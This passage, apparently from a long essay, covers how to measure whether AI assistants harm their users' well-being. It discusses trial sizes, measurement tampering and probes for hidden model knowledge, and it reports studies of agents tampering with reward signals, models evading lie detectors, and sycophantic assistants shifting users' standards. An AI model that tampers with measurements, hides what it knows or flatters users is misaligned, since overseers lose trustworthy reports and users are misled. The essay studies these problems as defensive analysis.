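n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² = 15.7 / δ².

1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, counting both directions, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

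Suppose an assistant lowers well-being by one standard deviation in 2 per cent of its users and does not affect the others. The average falls by 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 standard deviations, so the test needs about 39,200 people in each group. If the company can identify the vulnerable users in advance and tests only them, δ is 1 and about 16 people per group are enough. It would have to screen about 800 people to fill each group of 16, which is still far fewer than 39,200.

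Even the largest chatbot trial, Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold chatbots, could not have detected this. Two per cent of its participants is about 40 people, and a fall of 0.02 is well within the confidence interval for the average effect on emotional health.

A company that doesn't know who is vulnerable can still do better than looking at one average. It could divide users by background into 50 equal groups and test each one. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, it must use a stricter threshold for each test, which raises the number of people needed per group in each arm of the trial from 16 to about 35. Each arm then needs 1,750 people. The total stays this low only if the company guesses the right division. If only half of one background group is vulnerable, δ for that group is 0.5 and the total rises to nearly 6,900 per arm.

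Evaluators can also count the people who are doing very badly. If the harm is three standard deviations instead of one, comparing averages would take roughly 4,700 people per arm, while comparing how many people score more than two standard deviations below the normal average would take roughly 1,800. For a harm of one standard deviation, counting is no better than averaging.

Even 39,200 people is a small share of traffic for a product with millions of users. But it is hard to get trustworthy answers about well-being from that many people, whereas clicks and visits can be recorded without asking anyone.

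### Tampered measurements and what the model knows

If a system can interfere with the records themselves, all the measures may agree and still be wrong. The Alignment Research Center described such a case in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge". An AI guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera. The AI could protect the diamond, or it could let a thief take it and feed the camera a false picture. In the second case, the AI may have information that the owner lacks. The problem is how to train the AI to report whether the diamond is there when the owner can check only whether it appears to be there.

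*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the story into thousands of short computer programs. In each, a robber and a protector act on a vault, and then three measurements check its contents for hardness, shine and the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has rigged the other two measurements, so all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone. The paper also introduces three other datasets, which cover stories about an AI that has to make a profit, edited texts, and whether a program is correct.

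The task was to separate real successes from faked ones using a model that had learned to predict the measurements. The researchers had reliable answers only for simple cases without tampering. One of their methods applies the general test to the model's internal activity. When some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. The method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise such cases from that activity, then looks for the same signs when all the measurements are positive.

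This worked best on the profit stories, though far from perfectly, and it also beat the simple methods on the edited texts. With the diamonds, four techniques beat the simple methods, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a classifier trained on the true answers. On program correctness, the dataset most like ordinary work, no technique achieved much. Roger and colleagues note that failed tampering left no strong evidence in the last two datasets. They also created the tampering themselves, so the experiments don't show whether an AI that had learned to tamper would leave similar traces.

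Later work has made such methods more useful, but they are still not dependable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors of unusual internal activity. Some did well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a small auditing model found a larger model's secret more often when it was given information about that model's internal activity as well as its replies.

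Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police method that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones. The test gives a model a question with several possible answers and reads from its internal activity which one it treats as correct. Across eight models told to give wrong answers, the test recovered the concealed answer with an accuracy between 0.70 and 0.87. On questions the models couldn't answer, accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.40, where guessing would give 0.25. Dingeto concedes that a model trained to evade the test can defeat it. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it, but it also leaves out models trained against the detectors. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that merely asking a censored model to classify its own answers detected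 false ones well.

These methods suit Joan's lost benefits claim better than her changed career. The assistant received the website's error message, so there is information for a probe to detect. But the model may not represent the fact that it is leading her towards call centres, because training can strengthen a habit without the model representing why the habit works.

Results alone can sometimes reveal tampering. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) trained simple agents on a navigation task with an added reward signal, and gave some of them an extra action that let them tamper with this signal. All 20 agents without the action solved the task, compared with 4 of the 20 that had it. Late in training, the agents with the action used it on only 7.9 per cent of steps, less often than if they had chosen at random. Comparing the two groups' performance showed the damage, while counting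 how often agents used the action would have been a poor test.

### When the check becomes a target

Suppose the company trains ten versions of the assistant and releases the one that an outside judge scores highest. No version has trained on the judge's scores, but choosing the highest score still favors versions that the judge overrates. If the standard deviation of the versions' real worth is one point, and the judge's errors vary just as much, the winner will score about 2.2 points above average but be worth only about 1.1 points more than average.

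A held-out measure is one the company never uses for training or for choosing which model to release. This rule is hard to keep because developers also react to what they see. When emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 of Meta's chatbot, the developers changed their instructions to annotators and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell. The repair was sensible, but it made a normal emoji count weaker evidence that the chatbot wasn't courting users in some other way. The ceiling on win rates has the same weakness if developers adjust each version until it passes.

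Running the same test on an old and a new version does not make the comparison fair. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines validity as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure, and argues that using the same procedure throughout doesn't guarantee it. If a company picked the new version for its score on the test but didn't pick the old one that way, the test overstates only the new version's quality.

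The company can separate the checks that its developers consult every day from a sealed check that outsiders run. The outsiders would choose the questions, recruit the raters and tell the company only whether a version passed. A pass or fail gives developers much less to aim at than a score or a list of failed conversations. But a company that fails will change the model and try again, and each result gives it some information about the check, so the check needs new questions and raters after a few uses. The secrecy also makes a failed version harder to fix, because developers don't know why it failed.

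To verify independence, the outsiders could publish the method and the pass mark in advance and log every use of the check, but the log would miss informal leaks, such as a developer hearing about the questions in conversation. A better test is to build a second check by the same method and run it once on the released model. If the model does much better on the old check, its developers have probably optimised for it. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did something similar in 2019 with ImageNet, a collection of pictures that researchers had long used to compare image-recognition programs. On new pictures, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed. The team concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder, so a lower score on a fresh check doesn't by itself prove that the old one had become a target.

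The outsiders should also test whether the check can detect a bad version. They could include one that the company has deliberately trained to flatter people, without telling the raters which it is. If that version passes, the check misses flattery just as the users' ratings do, however carefully everyone has kept it sealed.

Keeping a check's questions secret from developers doesn't stop the assistants that raters use at home from influencing their judgment. A rater who has spent two years asking chatbots for advice may have learned from them what good advice sounds like. As more people use similar systems, it will become harder to find raters or a comparison group that these systems haven't influenced.

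## How to correct a measure when its judges have been influenced

Suppose an outside check finds that the assistant has been lowering its users' expectations to raise their Sunday scores. The company then has to repair the measure, which it would usually do in a loop:

1. Notice that the scores and people's lives have come apart.
2. Diagnose the cause, for instance that the assistant keeps telling users about people who are worse off.
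3. Change the measure, perhaps by adding a question about unpaid bills.
4. Retrain the assistant on the new measure.
5. Check again, because the new measure has weaknesses too and training may find them.

OpenAI went through much of this loop when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. It could act quickly because people still recognised and disliked flattery. The first and last steps always need people who can tell that something is wrong. If the assistant has changed what these people regard as normal, they may approve the shift they are supposed to catch. By June, Joan may call a budget with nothing set aside for emergencies a good one, because every budget she has seen since March looked like that. The company's own staff may agree with her if they use the assistant too.

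### How standards shift

People can get used to something that still hurts them. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues studied 2.18 billion US Twitter posts to see which weather people thought worth mentioning (*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, 2019). Unusual cold at first prompted more posts about the weather, but people stopped remarking on it after about five years. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

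People might have stopped commenting on extreme temperatures because they had learned to cope. To test this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still lowered people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped commenting without becoming more comfortable. The researchers then applied a baseline that shifts with people's expectations to a high-emissions projection for the rest of the century. The warming is very large relative to the climate of 1981–2010, but it almost vanishes relative to what people would have come to expect, and about a quarter of years would seem cooler than normal. Twitter posts show what people choose to talk about, so asking people directly might have produced a different result.

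A judge's standard can also shift within an hour. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call purple dots blue. This happened even when they were warned, or were told or paid to be consistent. Other participants likewise broadened what they counted as a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when these became rare. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue.

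If this carries over to people who check an assistant's replies, they will become lenient as bad replies multiply, which is when the company most needs them to be strict, and strict as bad replies disappear. But the direction may depend on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that a large body of research, mostly on visual search, found the opposite effect, with people missing more targets when targets are rare. A company would have to test which way its own checkers' standards shift.

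Neither study involved an AI system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested what happens when an AI system learns from slightly biased people and then advises others. Fifty people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A program trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time. New participants then judged each group before seeing the program's answer. They began without a bias, but by the last block of trials their first answers were "more sad" 61 per cent of the time.

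Participants were often unaware of how much the program had influenced them. Their bias did not grow when they exchanged answers with other people instead, and an accurate program improved their judgement. The researchers ran this loop only once. A company that retrained its system on the new participants' answers would be using more biased judges than it had at the start.

### A model with two gaps

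A small invented model shows how this can defeat a company that corrects every fault it sees. Call the difference between what the assistant does and what it should do the gap. Part of it is visible, because overseers still recognise it as wrong, and the rest no longer looks wrong to them. In each round:

- overseers remove half of the visible gap
- a tenth of what remains stops looking wrong and joins the unseen gap
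- the optimiser adds 1 new unit, which is visible at first.

If the visible gap is g at the start of a round, the overseers leave 0.5g. Of this, 0.05g becomes unseen and 0.45g stays visible. The next round therefore starts with

g′ = 0.45g + 1,

which settles where g = 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. From then on the unseen gap grows by 0.05 × 1.8, or about 0.09, every round. Nobody removes any of it, because nobody sees it. If the visible gap starts at 1, the unseen gap overtakes it in round 21. After 100 rounds the overseers still see a gap of 1.8, while the real one is 10.8.

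More generally, let c be the share of the visible gap that overseers remove, a the share of the remainder they get used to, and d the amount the optimiser adds. The visible gap settles at

g* = d / [1 − (1 − c)(1 − a)],

and the unseen gap grows by a(1 − c)g* a round.

| Case | Visible gap settles at | Unseen gap grows per round by | Unseen gap after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.8 | 0.09 | 9.0 |
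| Overseers get used to 1 per cent instead of 10 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Overseers remove 90 per cent instead of half | 1.1 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| The optimiser adds half a unit instead of 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| Overseers never get used to anything | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Faster correction helps because a fault that disappears quickly has no time to become normal. But the unseen gap still grows unless overseers remove everything at once or keep their standards fixed. The visible gap is also a poor guide to progress, because it is slightly larger when overseers never adapt than when they do. A company that counted complaints would therefore prefer overseers who had stopped noticing faults.

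The model assumes that everything overseers get used to is a fault. Some of it may be harmless, or better than what they wanted before, in which case the true gap is smaller than the model implies. The model also assumes that overseers never rediscover a fault they have got used to, though most proposed safeguards are meant to make them do so.

### Facebook changes its measure

In January 2018, Facebook replaced one measure with another. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product managers would stop aiming to help people find relevant content and would try to help them interact more with friends and family. He cited research that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with others. According to Fortune (2019), the research found that people felt better the more they interacted. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less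 time on Facebook as a result of the change.

Facebook also had a less publicised reason for changing its measure. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that likes, comments and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and that the company feared people might eventually leave. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected.

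CNN Business reports that Facebook built the first version in just over a month. A spokeswoman said that the change drew on a good deal of research, that Facebook had tested several versions, and that its ranking had counted likes, comments and shares before the change.

Before the multipliers, twenty significant comments earn 600 points, the same as 600 likes. Twenty comments from people congratulating a friend on her new baby and twenty from strangers insulting one another would both count as significant. The formula therefore also rewarded posts that started fights, though the research may have been right that people benefit from talking with friends.

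The change did some of what Facebook wanted. People spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and daily use mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said that their feeds had got worse. Its researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it earned comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

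Facebook's data scientists proposed several repairs. One was to remove a boost for posts that the system predicted would spread through a chain of reshares. In early tests on civic and health information, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. A manager who proposed extending it reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." (MSI was the new measure.) In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

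These documents can't show how much of the anger the ranking caused. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, and the publishers who complained had lost traffic. Outside evidence suggests that the ranking contributed. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) describes an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip that found articles on divisive topics had risen. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a study that found shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, though the researchers said it was difficult to know why.

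The data scientists had not got used to the anger. They noticed it within months and correctly looked for the cause in the reshares, so the first two steps of the loop worked. The third stalled because the company judged each proposed repair partly by whether it lowered the score that needed repairing. Meanwhile, the measure had changed what parties posted and, in some cases, what they stood for. Facebook could change the weights quickly, but that would not reverse the changes in the parties.

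### Standards recorded before exposure

The simplest protection against a moving standard is to record the standard before it moves. The company could ask Joan to rate ten sample budgets in March and keep her answers. If in June she gives a 7 to a budget she gave a 4 in March, her standard has changed, even if she says it hasn't. The company can do the same with the staff who check replies.

The experiments with dots and weather support this. Levari and colleagues could see the students' standards move only because they had fixed the dots' colours in advance. The students could not hold a standard steady by trying. Moore and colleagues' fixed climate record shows warming that the moving standard would hide. In the two-gap model, a comparison with the original standard after 20 rounds would reveal about 1.7 units of unseen gap.

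The main objection to anchoring an assistant to a record of past judgments is that old standards are often worse, and anchoring would lock them in. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. An assistant held to the standards of 1970 would have counted the change of mind that followed as damage, and might have argued against it. Levari and colleagues mention that people now call more things aggression, bullying and prejudice than they used to, but take no position on whether this is good.

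It is therefore safer to use a record to detect changes in people's standards than to use it as a target. If the record shows that Joan's standard has moved by three points, someone then has to find out why. Perhaps she has learned that a tight budget is the only honest one on her income. Using the record this way keeps moral progress possible, but people have to assess the change using their present judgement, which the assistant may have influenced.

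### Judges from outside the system's reach

The company could give that decision to people who have not used the assistant. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the first 50 participants, who had no program to advise them, became less biased as they went on. For questions of value, the company would also need its judges to hear arguments and discuss them, as members of a citizens' assembly do.

Ireland convened such an assembly in 2016, made up of 99 randomly selected citizens and chaired by a judge. After several weekends of evidence and discussion, a majority recommended ending the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters chose to remove it. A randomly chosen group can evidently reach a view on a bitterly disputed question that the public later accepts. It can also break with an old standard, which a record can't do. Public acceptance doesn't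 prove the assembly was right, however, and it would be much weaker evidence if an AI system had influenced the whole electorate.

Whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing papers also influences the members. If an assistant helps prepare the papers, it can influence the members even if they never use it. People who still avoid such systems may also be older, poorer or more suspicious of technology than most, which might affect their verdict on Joan's budget.

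### A body that owns the measure

People judge governments by inflation and unemployment, and many countries have a statistical office with some legal independence calculate both. An equivalent office for AI would choose the questions that Joan gets on Sundays, keep the records and decide when to change the formula. If such an office had controlled Facebook's measure, it could have changed the weights without first asking whether engagement would fall.

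Argentina shows why independence matters and how quickly a country can lose it. In 2007, the government replaced senior staff at the national statistics office who worked on the price index, and official inflation then stayed improbably low. In a 2013 paper, the economist Alberto Cavallo calculated inflation from prices he had collected from supermarket websites and found that it was nearly three times the official rate. The same method roughly matched the official figures in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. Outsiders could detect the corrupted measure because they could collect the prices themselves.

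They could not do that for Joan's well-being. Supermarket prices are public, but an independent body would need a law giving it access to the company's users and records. It would also have to decide what counts as doing well, which people dispute far more than the price of bread. Its staff could become attached to a formula as easily as Facebook's managers did. An independent body wouldn't be tempted to flatter the company, but its standards could still be wrong or drift over time.

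### Speed limits and rollback

A regulator could also limit how fast a system may change its users, for instance by requiring a pause when users' preferences move away from a comparison group's by more than a set amount. This could give people time to adapt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies slowly learn to cope with new dangers such as spam and online radicalisation, but that AI may produce new versions of these dangers faster than people can learn to recognise them.

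But a slow change can be harder to notice. People comparing the present with five years ago would see a gap of 10 points if the change was 2 points a year, but only half a point if it was a tenth of a point a year. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it arrived all at once. In Levari and colleagues' experiments, though, the students' standards shifted whether blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly. In the two-gap model, halving what the optimiser adds per round roughly halves the unseen gap after 100 rounds, but this only delays the damage. A speed limit is therefore useful only if somebody uses the extra time to check against a standard that isn't moving. It could also do harm, since someone leaving a violent partner may need to change her life in a week.

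If the checks fail, a company can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did in about a day in April 2025. Rollback is probably the best-tested safeguard, but it restores only the software. If the March assistant comes back in June, Joan will still have her June expectations, and she may rate it worse than the assistant that lowered them.

Users may even resist the correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they missed its warmth, and within days the company restored paying subscribers' access to the old model. The protesters may have had good reasons, and their protest doesn't prove that GPT-4o had influenced them. But if a system has made its users fond of it, a company that asks them whether to roll it back will get answers shaped by that fondness. The company could set the conditions for a rollback before release, though it might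 then withdraw a model that people rightly prefer.

People may recover when the influence ends. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues comparing AI systems with human persuaders, most of the change in people's policy attitudes had faded five to ten months later. However, those changes came from single conversations, and a party that has rewritten its platform to score well on a ranking formula has made commitments that don't fade by themselves.

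### When institutions no longer need people

These safeguards depend on institutions that respond when people object. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make institutions across a whole society less responsive, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument starts by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because the systems need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers who might refuse an order. An ideology that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear with that community.

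If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, firms and states need people less. Those that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't, so even leaders who dislike the change have a reason to go along with it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens.

Goodhart's law can also apply to a whole economy. Economic output has been a tolerable sign of human welfare partly because producing it required healthy, educated and reasonably contented people. If it no longer required them, output could keep growing while more and more of it went into computing facilities that benefit no one.

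Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution cannot be relied on to correct a failing one. If a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state just when the state had stopped depending on their taxes. Culture is not a reliable check either, because it shapes what people want. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, they also influence the voters and customers who are supposed to object.

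In the two-gap model, institutions that can ignore people have a lower c. If c falls to zero and overseers still get used to a tenth of what they see, the visible gap settles at 10 units. After that, for every unit the optimiser adds, another stops looking wrong to the overseers. People would complain far more than before, but the complaints would no longer increase.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies, including human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for individual people. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome these limits are, the stronger the reason to evade them. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

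Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) challenges Kulveit and colleagues' argument by asking when humans were ever in control. It notes that a lone individual has always been nearly powerless against a united society, but that societies rarely unite. It adds that AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude, so checks and balances should survive. The point about decentralisation has some force, especially if many people own capable systems. But Kulveit and colleagues don't assume collusion. In their account, each firm and government follows its own incentives, as Polish and Spanish parties did when they separately found that attacks worked on Facebook.

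*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, makes a more detailed case. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. This would concentrate wealth terribly, but it wouldn't disempower everybody. People with money would still decide which culture sells, and others would copy those who visibly flourished. According to the notes, handing decisions to an AI system that really served people's interests might even be an improvement. The notes rate scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI as roughly a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

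The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves people time to understand it better and to use AI to help them respond. This objection matters most for correcting a measure, but it assumes that people will recognise the problem as it grows. If Joan's standards move with her circumstances, she will have plenty of time to respond but see no reason to. The notes themselves describe a future in which people choose assistants that play down the danger, a scenario their author found more convincing than expected.

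Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often interpreted, resisted and redirected new technology. He expects conflict over AI to begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people anticipate them. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that moves in one direction, including the two-gap model, whose overseers never rebel. However, Jedlička offers his historical comparisons mainly as illustrations, and people will rebel only if they still think that something is wrong.

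We may be able to partly measure how much time there is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the AI share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely consumed culture people still create. Starting these records now would provide a baseline from before people get used to the change. The records would show how much influence people had given up, but not whether their lives were worse as a result.
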